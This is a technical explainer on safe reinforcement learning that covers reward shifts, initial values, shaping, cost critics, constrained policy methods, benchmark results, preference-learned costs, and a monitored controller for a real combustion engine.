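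In *Reward function and initial values*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat identify the threshold between these behaviours. If every step away from the goal earns r, the critical initial value is r/(1−γ). Above it, the agent explores systematically, and at exactly this value it starts by choosing at random. Below it, places the agent has already visited look better than new ones, so it keeps returning to them, which they call "moving round in circles". They tested the theory in a maze of 400 cells, but left out the low starting values because the agent took too long to reach the goal. Agents with optimistic starting values found the goal sooner, but later needed more steps per trial because they were still exploring.

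Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, apply the same equivalence to neural networks. In their maze, a negative shift led to faster learning than a bonus for rarely visited states. An agent collects such a bonus only after reaching a new state, whereas optimism makes the state attractive beforehand. But in a network the optimism may fade early, because an update for one throttle setting also changes the estimates for settings the agent hasn't tried. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) uses a shift to help an agent escape a mediocre policy.

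### Hints that cancel out

A shift changes every initial estimate by the same amount. *Potential-based shaping* can change them state by state. The designer gives each state a potential Φ(s), a rough guess at how good it is, and adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that a Q-learning agent with this extra reward makes the same updates as one without it whose entries start higher by Φ(s).

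The extra reward steers the agent away from heat early in training but does not change the best policy, even though it can look like a safety penalty. Suppose a hot engine has a potential of −10 and a cool one has 0, with γ = 0.99. Heating up then earns −9.9, staying hot earns 0.1 per step, and cooling down earns 10. If the engine cools one step after heating up, the 10 is discounted to 9.9, which cancels the penalty. If it stays hot forever, the discounted rewards of 0.1 also add up to 9.9. An engineer who wants the trained agent to keep the engine cooler needs an ordinary penalty or a limit.

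A lasting penalty can trap an agent in ways that a temporary hint does not. Matignon and colleagues first penalised their maze agent by the squared distance to the goal, and after some trials it got stuck in dead ends close to the goal. When they put the distance into the initial estimates instead, the agent learned much faster and did not get stuck, because experience corrected the misleading estimates.

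A constant reward shift is potential-based shaping with the same potential in every state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) uses this link to point out a condition that Sun and colleagues omit. The potential must be zero once an episode has ended, or the shaping can change the best policy. For b = −1 and γ = 0.99, the constant potential is 100, so the shaping must add −100 to the reward for the step that ends the episode. This is the same penalty that the motor toolbox applies for tripping. *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning* (2014) makes a similar correction for video games, with a final reward that accounts for the steps the agent avoided by ending early.

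A good potential doesn't help if the agent's initial estimates are badly off. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent on a 25-by-25 grid the best possible potential, the true optimal values. With initial estimates of −1 or +1, the agent still hadn't settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. An agent that starts at −1 tends to repeat whatever it tried early on, while one that starts at +1 has to try every action, possibly several times.

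### A cost estimate that starts at zero

Trying every action in every state wastes time in a maze, but on an engine it means running every throttle setting at every temperature, including the settings that overheat it.

This affects a separate cost signal directly. Suppose the agent keeps a second table, $Q_c(s,a)$, for the expected discounted cost, and allows only actions whose entry is at most 5. Costs are never negative, so a table that starts at zero treats every untried throttle setting as harmless. The agent is also slow to change its mind. With the indicator cost, $\gamma_c$ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the first hot second raises the entry from 0 to 0.1. If the engine stays in the same hot state at the same setting, the entry after n seconds is

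$$100\,(1 - 0.999^n),$$

which first exceeds 5 after 52 hot seconds. The limit is in force throughout, but it has no effect until then.

The remedy is to start the cost table high. If every entry starts at 100, the largest possible total, every setting is forbidden until there is evidence that it is safe. The engineer then has to mark at least one setting, such as idling, as safe in advance so that the agent can act at all, and the agent explores only the settings the engineer has cleared. Even if someone else runs a harmless setting to collect evidence, its entry needs 2,995 cool seconds, about 50 minutes, to fall from 100 to 5. Starting at 6 would reduce this to 183 seconds, but three cool minutes are weak evidence of safety in an engine that takes ten minutes to overheat.

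Shifting the signal has the same effect as changing the table's starting values. If the designer records a cool second as −1 and a hot one as 0, a table that starts at zero acts like one that starts at 100, provided the limit also drops by 100. Subtracting 1 from the cost therefore makes the agent more cautious, whereas the same shift in reward makes it explore more.

Separate reward and cost tables let the engineer set optimism about output and caution about safety independently. If both tables start high, the agent explores for higher output, but only among settings it has reason to think are safe. With a single penalised reward, one initial value controls both, and raising it makes untried settings attractive whether they are productive or dangerous.

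Pessimism can't replace missing knowledge, though. In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons prove that if a search method starts without knowing what actions do, its worst-case number of steps can't grow more slowly than Q-learning's. Building a map helps on some layouts, but the agent can only plan through places it has already explored. Evidence about an engine therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as a simulator, the manufacturer's ratings or records of past operation. Pessimism is well suited to learning only from records, because the agent can't test an optimistic guess. For that setting, Sun and colleagues shift rewards upwards, which makes actions missing from the data look worse, and they report that this improves the results of existing algorithms.

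### Idling for ever without a discount factor

So far, the sign has affected how the agent learns but not which policy is best. Without discounting, it can also affect whether the standard equations and algorithms find the best policy.

An example engine can either idle, which yields 0, or shut down permanently, which yields a single 1. The 1 can be a reward, perhaps for a clean shutdown, or a cost, perhaps for restarting the plant. These are different tasks, so comparing them doesn't contradict the rule that negating a reward and swapping max for min changes nothing.

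| | The 1 is a reward | The 1 is a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | Shut down sooner or later | Idle for ever |
| Best total | 1 | 0 |
| Optimality equation | V = max(V, 1) | J = min(J, 1) |
| Solutions | Every V from 1 upwards | Every J from 0 to 1 |

If the 1 is a reward, the correct value is V = 1. Shutting down now gives 1, and idling gives 0 now plus a value of 1 for later, which is also 1. Idling therefore attains the maximum at every step, yet an agent that idles forever earns nothing. Optimistic initial values make this worse because if the agent's entry for idling starts at 50, each idle step replaces it with 0 + 50, so it never falls. In the maze, initial optimism fades only because of discounting or a step cost.

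If the 1 is a cost, we can use the equation to test reliably whether a policy is optimal. With the correct value J = 0, idling gives 0 and shutting down gives 1, so only the best policy attains the minimum. In *Stable Optimal Control and Semicontractive Dynamic Programming*, Bertsekas (2017) states the general rule that when costs are never negative, a fixed policy is optimal if and only if it attains the minimum in the equation with the correct values. *Semilinear Dynamic Programming* (2025) gives the same rule for systems with random effects.

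With costs, the difficulty is finding those correct values. Policy iteration, a standard algorithm, computes the value of the current policy and then switches to any action that looks better. If it starts with a policy of shutting down, that policy's cost is 1. Idling for one step and then shutting down also costs 1, so the algorithm may not switch. Only idling for ever avoids the cost, and comparing single steps doesn't reveal that. With a discount factor of 0.99, idling first would cost 0.99, and the algorithm would switch.

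Mathematicians have studied the two cases separately since the 1960s. David Blackwell's "Positive dynamic programming" covers rewards that are never negative, and Ralph Strauch's negative dynamic programming covers rewards that are never positive, or costs. *Regular Policies in Abstract Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2016) contrasts both with discounted problems with bounded costs, which are well behaved. *On Stationary Policies* (Orkin, 1974) cites Blackwell's result that if any optimal policy exists in a positive problem with countably many states, some optimal policy follows the same rule at every step. In the engine example, shutting down at once is such a policy.

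The policy that minimizes the cost as written may not be the one a designer wants. In an example from Bertsekas's 2017 paper, a quantity grows by a fixed factor at each step unless the controller acts, and the only cost is the square of the control effort. Suppose an engine's deviation from its target temperature grows by 10% per step. Doing nothing costs 0 and is therefore optimal, but a deviation of 10 degrees would reach about 1,170 after 50 steps. If policy iteration starts from a linear controller that keeps the engine stable, it never reaches the policy of doing nothing. It converges to the lowest-cost linear controller that brings the deviation back to zero, with a total cost of 21 for the same initial deviation. An engineer would prefer this controller, even though doing nothing has a lower cost.

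Including the deviation in the cost fixes this example, but discounting by 0.99 doesn't, because the squared deviation grows by 21% per step and the costs have no upper bound. Bertsekas adds a small penalty for every state away from the target and shows that, as the penalty shrinks towards zero, the optimal cost approaches that of the best stable policy. For this engine, any penalty on the squared deviation, however small, makes the total cost of doing nothing infinite.

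### Methods that require one sign

Putting a penalty inside the reward usually mixes signs, since torque adds to the reward and overheating subtracts from it. Undiscounted tasks with mixed signs fall outside both classical theories, which assume that all rewards have the same sign. Bertsekas notes that in some shortest-path problems with mixed signs, the true optimal values may not even satisfy the Bellman equation.

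One family of policy-search methods also needs non-negative rewards, because it treats a reward as the probability that an action succeeded and raises the agent's preference for each action in proportion to its reward. Suppose two throttle settings earn rewards of 0.2 and 0.4, and the agent starts by choosing them equally often. After one update, it chooses them 33% and 67% of the time. If the designer adds 1 to both rewards, the shares become 46% and 54%, so the agent learns more slowly, although the same setting is still better. If the designer subtracts 1 instead, the rewards are −0.8 and −0.6, which can't be probabilities. A program that still divides each reward by their total gives the worse setting a 57% share.

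A related family of methods uses the exponential of the reward as a probability, so rewards must be zero or negative. This suits tasks written as costs. The safety modulation method from the small engine problem, by contrast, requires positive rewards.

Guarantees for exploration can also depend on the sign of the rewards. Simple random exploration can take exponentially long in the worst case. In *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022) analyse when it is good enough. They assume that rewards are never negative and add up to at most 1 per episode. A designer can meet this condition by shifting and rescaling the rewards if all episodes have the same length.

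## Simulated robots that learn a separate cost estimate

Separate tables for reward and cost work only when the map is small. A walking robot has dozens of joint angles and speeds, which have too many combinations for a table, so researchers use neural networks instead. They mostly train these networks on simulated robots, which can fall over or hit obstacles millions of times without damage.

### What a separate cost adds to the learner

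In a standard actor-critic learner, one network, the *actor*, is the policy, and another, the *critic*, estimates the return. To handle a separate cost signal, the designer adds a cost limit, a second critic to estimate future cost, and a rule for combining reward and cost when training the actor.

Zhang and Guo train their cost critic towards the target

$$c(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[Q_c(s',a')\big],$$

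which is the cost of this step plus the discounted estimate for the next state, averaged over the actions the current policy would take there. Q-learning would use the best next action instead of the average, but the agent doesn't choose its actions by cost alone. Suppose the policy pushes an engine with probability 0.8, at an estimated future cost of 10, and eases it otherwise, at a cost of 2. The average is 8.4. A minimum would give 2, the cost of a much more careful agent.

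A single critic could estimate the return of r − λc directly, but its estimates would be out of date whenever λ changed. With separate critics, the combined value can be recalculated for a new λ without retraining. For example, an action with an estimated return of 40 and an estimated cost of 6 has a combined value of 22 at λ = 3 and 10 at λ = 5.

### A policy-gradient learner with a multiplier

Policy-gradient methods adjust the actor's weights directly, so that actions that turned out well become more likely. A widely used one is proximal policy optimization, or PPO. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, set out the version with a multiplier, PPO-Lagrangian. In each round, the learner

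1. runs the current policy and records the reward and cost of every step,
2. uses the critics to compute two *advantages* for each action: $A^R$, how much more reward it leads to than the policy's average in that state, and $A^C$, the same for cost,
3. combines them as $A^R - \lambda A^C$,
4. makes actions with a positive combined advantage more likely and the others less likely,
5. trains both critics on the new records, and
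6. raises λ if the average cost was above the limit and lowers it otherwise, as in the small engine problem.

Suppose opening the throttle at 105 °C has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 0.5. With λ = 3 the combined advantage is 0.5, so the action becomes more likely. With λ = 5 it is −0.5, so the action becomes less likely.

PPO also removes the incentive to change an action's probability too far in one round, because the records come from the old policy and are a poor guide to a very different one. With a clip of 0.2, raising an action's probability from 0.30 brings no further gain past 0.36.

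### Constrained policy optimization

PPO-Lagrangian raises its multiplier only after the policy has broken the limit. Constrained policy optimization, which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, is designed to keep every update within the limit. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a direct extension of trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an earlier method that looks for the largest gain in reward from a small change in the policy.

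Let x be the change in the actor's weights. The learner measures the policy's current expected cost $J_C$ and estimates two gradients, g for reward and b for cost, which give the change in each total per unit of change in the weights. It then solves

$$\max_x\; g^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C + b^\top x \le d, \qquad \tfrac12 x^\top H x \le \delta.$$

The matrix H measures how strongly a change in the weights alters the action probabilities, and δ is the largest alteration allowed in one update.

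For example, suppose a policy has only two weights and each step can have a length of at most 1. If the reward gradient is g = (4, 3) and the cost gradient is b = (2, 0), the best step for reward alone is (0.8, 0.6), which adds 5 to the reward and 1.6 to the cost. If the current cost is 24 and the limit is 25, that step would break the limit. The learner instead takes (0.5, 0.87), which adds 4.6 to the reward and brings the cost to exactly 25.

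If the current cost is 30, no permitted step brings it down to 25. The learner then ignores reward and takes the step that lowers cost fastest, (−1, 0). The cost falls to 28 and the reward falls by 4.

Solving this problem gives the learner a new multiplier for each update, so it never uses an outdated one. The weakness is that the learner relies on straight-line predictions from noisy data. If it had estimated b as (1, 0) when the cost was 24, it would have predicted a cost of 24.8, taken the full step towards reward and ended up with an actual cost of 25.6.

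### From Safety Gym to CRAX

In 2019, Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei at OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for comparing such methods. A robot has to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box to a target, and it incurs a cost when it touches obstacles or enters marked hazards. They set a cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode. The versions of PPO and TRPO with a multiplier generally kept the cost near the limit. Constrained policy optimization tended to exceed it, which Ray and colleagues attributed to approximation errors.

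*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) is a newer benchmark that runs the simulation on a graphics processor. It has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. Some are harder versions of the Safety Gym tasks, while others require a humanoid to walk under a low ceiling or a six-legged robot to walk without using certain legs. Tomilin and colleagues trained seven safe methods and ordinary PPO for 500 million steps per run, with ten runs each and a cost limit of 25. All the runs together took two weeks on one graphics processor. They estimate that the same runs would have taken close to a year in Safety-Gymnasium, the main successor to Safety Gym.

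The table gives the results for all 24 combinations of task and level. A method wins a combination if it earns the highest reward among the methods that stayed within the limit.

| Method | Treatment of cost | Wins | Within limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 12% |
| PPOCost | Fixed penalty with a weight of 1 | 1 | 50% |
| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining allowance to the state | 1 | 25% |
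| PPO-Lagrangian | Multiplier | 2 | 96% |
| PPO-PID | Multiplier with extra control terms | 1 | 79% |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 3 | 58% |
| P3O | Penalty that grows while the limit is broken | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | Restricts each policy update | 6 | 83% |

The fixed penalty was too strict or too weak, depending on the task. With a weight of 1 at the easiest level, a humanoid with a speed limit incurred a cost of 1.0, only 4% of its allowance, while a robot pushing a block incurred 150.8, six times its allowance.

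The last column doesn't show how far a method exceeded the limit. PPO-PID exceeded it five times, with costs between 25.2 and 26.5, while PPOCost exceeded it twelve times, with costs between 33.8 and 418. The column also counts robots that hardly do anything as staying within the limit. At the hardest level of the six-legged task, PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of only 1.4 but a reward of 0.0.

The ranking by wins also depends on settings unrelated to safety. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered PPO's clip from 0.3 to 0.1, the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O on the easiest pushing task rose from 25–34 to about 81, with costs still close to the limit. That is more than FOCOPS earned at any setting they tried. An engineer choosing between these methods should tune the ordinary learner before concluding that the constraint caused a low reward.

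Experiments with few runs can mislead too. Averaged over tasks and methods, the 95% confidence interval extended about 40% on either side of the mean with three runs and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with twenty, because the first three happened to give similar results.

### Multipliers that react too late

The usual multiplier keeps rising until the cost falls below the limit, which led to the swings in the small engine problem. A term for the current violation damped them there. PID control, short for proportional-integral-derivative control, also adds a term for how fast the cost is rising:

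$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,e + K_I \textstyle\sum e + K_D \max(0, \Delta C)\big),$$

where e is the cost minus the limit, ΔC is the change in cost since the last round, and the three factors K are gains that the designer sets. Sootla and colleagues explain that the ordinary multiplier corresponds to the middle, integral term alone.

The table below compares the two for one fixed sequence of costs, with a limit of 25, all gains at 0.1, and a running sum that can't fall below zero.

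| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 15 | 20 | 24 | 35 | 45 | 35 | 27 | 23 |
| Integral term only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | **4.2** | 4.0 |
| All three terms | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 3.1 | **6.0** | 5.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 |

The ordinary multiplier peaks in round 7, when the cost is nearly back at the limit. With all three terms, the multiplier peaks in round 5, when the cost is highest. A small penalty also appears in round 3, before the cost crosses the limit, because the cost is rising. In a real run, the higher penalty would change the later costs.

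In CRAX, PID control reduced violations during training. At the easiest level, PPO-PID broke the limit by less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either broke it. P3O, which won most often, also broke the limit most during training on nearly every task where violations occurred. On the humanoid with a speed limit, P3O's cost averaged more than twice the limit over training, although it finished within the limit. An engineer who trains on a real machine would care more about violations during training than about the final score.

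PPO-PID tends to finish just above the limit, possibly because its proportional gain was 10 and its integral gain only 0.01. A purely proportional controller applies no penalty when the error is zero, so it settles a little off target. A test by Tomilin and colleagues fits this explanation on the goal task, where the final cost was 25.1 with the standard gains, 28.3 with the proportional gain cut to 1, and 24.4 with the integral gain raised to 0.1. The pushing task didn't show the same pattern, and each setting had only three runs.

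### Noisy estimates that hide danger

A cost critic makes errors, and the learner tends to choose actions whose cost the critic underestimates. Suppose a robot has ten actions, each with a true future cost of 10, and the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of the ten estimates averages about 6.9. If the robot may take only actions with an estimated cost below 8, at least one will pass about 82% of the time, although none should.

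The usual remedy is to train two critics and use the more cautious estimate. This is the lower estimate for reward, because the learner is drawn to actions whose reward it overestimates, and the higher estimate for cost. If two independent, normally distributed estimates have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, the lower averages 8.87 and the higher 11.13. In *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling*, Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues (2026) take the higher of two cost estimates to be cautious.

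Copying the reward critic's code for the cost critic makes the problem worse, because that code takes the lower of two estimates. With ten actions, the lowest apparent cost then averages 6.3, compared with 8.7 if the program uses the higher estimate for each action. But if the program stores costs as negative rewards, the minimum is correct, because the lower of −8.87 and −11.13 is −11.13, which represents the higher cost. As in the Bellman equations, changing the sign requires switching between minimum and maximum.

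Two critics trained on the same data share some of their errors, which weakens the remedy. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the higher estimate averages only 10.56.

How much a biased critic matters depends on where the learner uses it. PPO-Lagrangian can update its multiplier from the costs it measures in actual episodes, so an estimate that is 3 too low in every state can't make the policy appear to meet the limit. Zhang and Guo's method is more exposed, because the critic's estimate directly changes the reward. They worry more about exaggerated risk, so they add a term to the critic's training that penalises large estimates. Even a small term can have a large effect. If its weight is μ and the critic could fit each state exactly, an engine that is hot for ever would have an estimated cost of

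$$\frac{1}{1+\mu-\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.99 and μ = 0.01, the estimate is 50, half the true value of 100. Each update shrinks the estimate by only about 1%, but the next update starts from the shrunken estimate, so the error builds up.

Dawood and colleagues use their cautious estimate in an unusual way. One network learns the task without any regard for cost, and a second network, the regulator, multiplies each part of the proposed action by a factor ρ between 0 and 1. The regulator learns to minimise

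$$\beta\,Q_c(s, \rho a) - \kappa \log \rho,$$

where β and κ are fixed weights. The first term favours smaller actions if they cost less, and the second stops the regulator from shrinking everything to zero. If the estimated cost is 4ρ and both weights are 1, the best factor is 0.25, so the robot moves a joint with a quarter of the proposed force.

On simulated robots with speed limits, the method reduced total cost during training by a factor of up to 126 compared with rival methods, over three runs per method. Dawood and colleagues describe the limit as zero, but the fixed weights still trade cost against action size, so it works like a penalty rather than a strict limit. The method also assumes that smaller actions are safer, which suits a robot with a speed limit. On an engine, that assumption could be dangerous if one of the actions were the speed of the coolant pump.

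### Choosing the limit

CRAX sets the same cost limit of 25 for every task, but its episodes last between 200 and 2,000 steps, so the limit is much stricter on some tasks than on others. If every unsafe step costs 1, the robot may be unsafe for 12.5% of the shortest episodes but only 1.25% of the longest. On two of the eight tasks at the easiest level, even ordinary PPO stayed within the limit, so the limit didn't test the safe methods there.

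Li and colleagues tested a uniform limit directly. They normally allowed a cost of 5 for three walking and running robots with speed limits, 20 for reaching a goal, 35 for pushing a box and 40 for pressing buttons. When they set the limit to 20 everywhere, the returns of PPO-Lagrangian changed as follows:

| Task | Usual limit | Return at usual limit | Return at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 5 | 2,619 | 2,803 |
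| Walker2d (walking) | 5 | 3,057 | 3,075 |
| Humanoid (walking) | 5 | 5,876 | 6,248 |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 | 1.81 |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 | 2.62 |

PPO-Lagrangian lost 62% of its return on Push and 71% on Button, the last two tasks. Li and colleagues say that returns on these tasks fell to near zero, which is an exaggeration for PPO-Lagrangian. Quadrupling the limit for the other robots, by contrast, raised their returns by 7% or less.

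Tomilin and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they tried limits of 15, 25 and 35 with PPO-Lagrangian. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the reward by much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it. This is probably because a robot with a high limit has already taken the risks that earn the most reward, so raising the limit further only allows risks that earn less.

Li and colleagues conclude that limits should rise with the difficulty of the task, so that comparisons between methods remain informative. That makes sense for a benchmark, but not for a real machine, because an engine's insulation tolerates the same amount of heat however hard the job is. If a limit based on the machine's tolerance makes the return collapse, the task needs better equipment or a different design.

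According to Zhang and colleagues, learners with a near-zero limit on the cost of a whole episode often either stop improving or exceed the limit. A single mistake in thousands of steps is enough to break the limit, and the episode's total cost doesn't show which action was at fault. Zhang and colleagues prefer to cap the expected future cost in every state, so that the learner gets a signal closer to the mistake.

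### Adding the remaining allowance to the state

If the limit applies to each run, the right action depends on how much of the allowance the robot has already used. Sootla and colleagues illustrate this with two routes that cross inside a hazardous area. Each route is safe as a whole, but a robot that switches from one to the other at the crossing can exceed the limit. Without the cost so far in its state, the robot has no basis for choosing which route to follow after the crossing.

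Their remedy is to add the remaining allowance z to the state. It starts at the limit, $z_0 = d$, and changes at each step by

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma_c}.$$

Without discounting, this is just subtraction. With discounting, dividing by $\gamma_c$ makes the unused allowance grow. An engine with $\gamma_c$ = 0.99 and a limit of 5 that stays cool for 300 seconds has an allowance of about 102. Overheating forever from then on has a discounted cost of only 100, so the agent is allowed to do it. The original definition of the limit has the same loophole, but here the growing allowance is part of the agent's state.

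Sootla and colleagues argue that the extra information is often crucial for limits on an average too, but their example doesn't establish this. Suppose the first route costs 20 before the crossing and 5 after it, the second costs 5 and then 20, and the limit is 25. A robot with no memory could choose each half of its route by tossing a coin. A run that switches from the first route to the second costs 40 in total, and one that switches the other way costs 10. The average over all four combinations is still 25, so the robot meets the average limit, although a quarter of its runs cost 40. To prevent those runs, the robot needs to know its remaining allowance. For an average limit, this information may still make training easier.

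Simmer uses the allowance to make training safer. It starts with a strict allowance and raises it towards the real limit as the policy improves. In one version, a controller lowers the allowance again if costs run too high, instead of adjusting the multiplier.

An agent doesn't necessarily use extra information well. In CRAX, PPOSauté, which adds the allowance to the state, stayed within the limit in only a quarter of cases. The result depended heavily on the discount factor for the allowance. At 0.95, PPOSauté practically ignored the limit on all three tasks that Tomilin and colleagues tested, with costs from 84 to 102. At 0.999, it stayed within the limit on all three, but its reward was slightly below zero on two of them.

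### Costs learned from comparisons

An engineer can read a temperature from a sensor, but there is no sensor for whether a robot drives too aggressively. People can still say which of two recorded runs was safer. A common way to turn such answers into costs is the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that someone prefers run 1 to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat C_2 - \hat C_1)}},$$

where $\hat C_1$ and $\hat C_2$ are the estimated costs. If run 2 costs 2 more than run 1, people should prefer run 1 about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the estimates to fit the answers. Labels that mark each run as safe or unsafe place the limit at an estimated cost of zero.

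Li and colleagues point out that the model can rank every run correctly and still underestimate the average cost. Suppose the limit is 20, three runs have a true cost of 15, and one has a true cost of 100. The true average is about 36, well over the limit. A model that assigns −1 to each safe run and +2.5 to the unsafe one ranks and labels every run correctly, but its average is −0.125, so the policy appears safe.

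Their remedy is a dead zone, which means training pushes the estimated cost of each unsafe run above a margin δ instead of just above zero. If this raises the estimate for the disaster from 2.5 to 3.5, the average rises to +0.125 and the policy no longer passes.

On the goal task, with a true limit of 20, the standard model led to a true cost of 27.0 even though its estimate was close to zero. With the dead zone, the true cost was 18.5, and the return fell only from 24.3 to 23.4. A program that knew the true costs supplied the 20,000 answers without errors, so the experiment didn't test the method with people who disagree or make mistakes. The margin δ also needs tuning. Doubling it from 1 to 2 reduced the cost to 16.5 and the return to 22.5.

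In Safe RLHF (2023), Dai and colleagues applied the same separation of reward and cost to language models. They collected separate human judgements of how helpful and how harmless each answer was, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. They used both models, with a multiplier, to adjust the language model. With a single overall ranking, each annotator would have to decide how much harm a helpful answer can excuse, but separate judgements let the developer decide this by setting a limit.

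Li and colleagues compared their dead-zone method with Safe RLHF and ordinary PPO in a preliminary test on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, with another AI model as the judge. The win rates for helpfulness and harmlessness were 80.7% and 82.1% for the dead-zone method, 79.4% and 76.5% for Safe RLHF, and 72.5% and 60.7% for ordinary PPO. The average estimated cost was −3.03 for the dead-zone method, −2.97 for Safe RLHF and −0.57 for ordinary PPO. If the cost limit was zero, as in the rest of their work, ordinary PPO met it on average. Safe RLHF also earned a higher estimated reward than ordinary PPO, 4.05 against 2.78. A cost limit can't raise the highest achievable reward, so at least part of the difference must come from how well each method trained.

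## Two real machines: a combustion engine and a walking robot

Researchers have also trained agents for real machines. One agent learned from scratch to control a combustion engine on a test bench, so the researchers had to protect the engine from the start. Another learned in simulation to control a four-legged robot whose motors overheat, and ran on the real robot only afterwards.

### Combustion without a spark

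In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Engine Control*, Bedei, Koch and colleagues (2025) used DDPG, the algorithm from the simulated motor, to control the load of a half-litre, single-cylinder research engine. The engine ran on homogeneous charge compression ignition, in which the piston compresses premixed fuel and air until the mixture ignites by itself. The burn is fast but relatively cool, which makes the engine efficient and keeps nitrogen oxide and soot emissions low.

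The valves trap some exhaust gas in the cylinder to make the next cycle's mixture hot enough to ignite. Each cycle therefore affects the next, and an incomplete burn can lead to a misfire. A cycle lasts 0.08 seconds at 1,500 revolutions per minute, and at each one the agent chose how long to trap exhaust gas and how long to inject petrol and ethanol.

The main danger is that cylinder pressure rises too steeply, which can damage mechanical parts. Bedei and colleagues set a limit of 5 bar per degree of crankshaft rotation, and one degree takes about a ninth of a millisecond. Misfires interrupt the tests but don't harm the engine directly.

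They guarded against steep pressure rise, not high temperature. The test bench held the coolant at 90 °C and the oil at 105 °C, so the agent never had to deal with slow overheating. Pressure rise is easier to guard against in one respect, because it occurs in the same cycle as the action that causes it. Checking one cycle ahead is enough for pressure but would be too late for an engine that takes ten minutes to overheat.

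### A reward made of penalties

The agent's reward is a sum of terms for load error, changes in combustion timing from cycle to cycle, pressure rise, unsafe actions and efficiency. Each term has a ceiling of zero, so the reward is never positive and the agent in effect minimises a cost. If the pressure rise exceeds its limit by x bar per degree, the pressure term is

$$\min\big(0,\; -0.25\tanh(20x-2) - x - 0.241\big).$$

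Bedei and colleagues first considered squared errors, but these produce very large corrections far from the target, which can destabilise training, and very weak ones close to it. The tanh function avoids the very large corrections because it levels off for large inputs, and the added straight-line term keeps some incentive to improve when the error is large.

The agent may still earn more reward by accepting this penalty. Exceeding the pressure limit by 0.2 lowers the reward by 0.68, while a load error of 0.5 bar lowers it by 0.98. An agent that could remove that load error by going 0.2 over the limit would gain 0.30. Because the reward is never positive, an agent could also gain from a misfire that ended an episode, as the simulated motor's agent did by tripping the protection.

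The main problem is that the agent learns from a penalty only after the engine has taken the harmful action, and a better penalty weight would not have solved this. Bedei and colleagues warn that a single unsuitable input can severely damage the engine or shut it down. Early in training, 88.5% of the agent's choices in one group of cycles were outside the safe area. A separate cost signal would have the same weakness, since its critic and multiplier also learn from violations. The researchers also could not simply restrict the settings to a safe range, because that range depends on the previous cycle and nobody knew its limits.

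### A monitor between the agent and the engine

Bedei and colleagues therefore measured the safe range first. A measurement program started from a setting known to be safe and moved away from it in small steps along many fixed directions. Whenever the pressure rose too steeply or the load fell more than 0.3 bar below its target, the program recorded the distance and turned back. Because combustion is partly random, the program averaged repeated readings. For example, if it had to turn back at distances of 0.8 and 0.6 in the same direction, it set the limit at 0.7. It kept separate limits for different combustion timings in the previous cycle.

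During training, a monitor compares each proposed action with these measurements, using a method called k-nearest neighbours. It

1. finds the measured directions closest to the direction of the proposed action,
2. averages their limits, giving more weight to close directions and to limits with more readings behind them,
3. adds a tolerance of 0.15, and
4. shortens the action to that distance if it goes further.

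Suppose the two relevant directions have equal weights and limits of 0.6 and 0.8. The monitor then allows a distance of 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85. It leaves an action at a distance of 0.8 unchanged and cuts one at 1.0 back to 0.85 by moving it straight towards the safe starting point. The agent also receives a penalty that grows with the excess, so it learns to propose safer actions.

The monitor's tolerance allows small violations. Bedei and colleagues accept these because they set the limits conservatively and wanted the agent to learn where the boundary lies. The monitor, which ran on the engine's real-time control unit, also served as the fallback when the policy's output came late. This could happen because the policy ran on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer that can't guarantee output on time.

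The measurements made before training covered 68,000 cycles, or about 1.5 hours of engine running, which was longer than the training itself, which converged after about 50,000 cycles, or 1.1 hours. Bedei and colleagues call the reliance on prior measurements a key limitation. They would like the monitor to learn its limits during training, but that would change the conditions under which the agent learns.

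### Results on the test bench

The monitor intervened less as training went on. In one group of cycles, the share of actions outside the safe area fell from 88.5% at the start to 53.2% after 12,500 training cycles and 12.9% after 27,000, when the monitor was still correcting about one action in eight. These figures include the random noise added for exploration.

The trained agent followed its load target with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.1374 bar, about 5% of a 3-bar target. A neural-network controller trained on the measurement data had a smaller error, 0.107 bar, but it exceeded the pressure limit in 330 cycles of the validation run, by an average of 1.18 bar per degree. The agent exceeded the limit in 19 cycles, by an average of 0.61 bar per degree. The neural-network controller could not take the limit into account, so the comparison shows the benefit of including the limit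 but not whether that benefit came from the monitor or the penalty. The agent's mean efficiency was also higher, at 30.2% against 28.8%.

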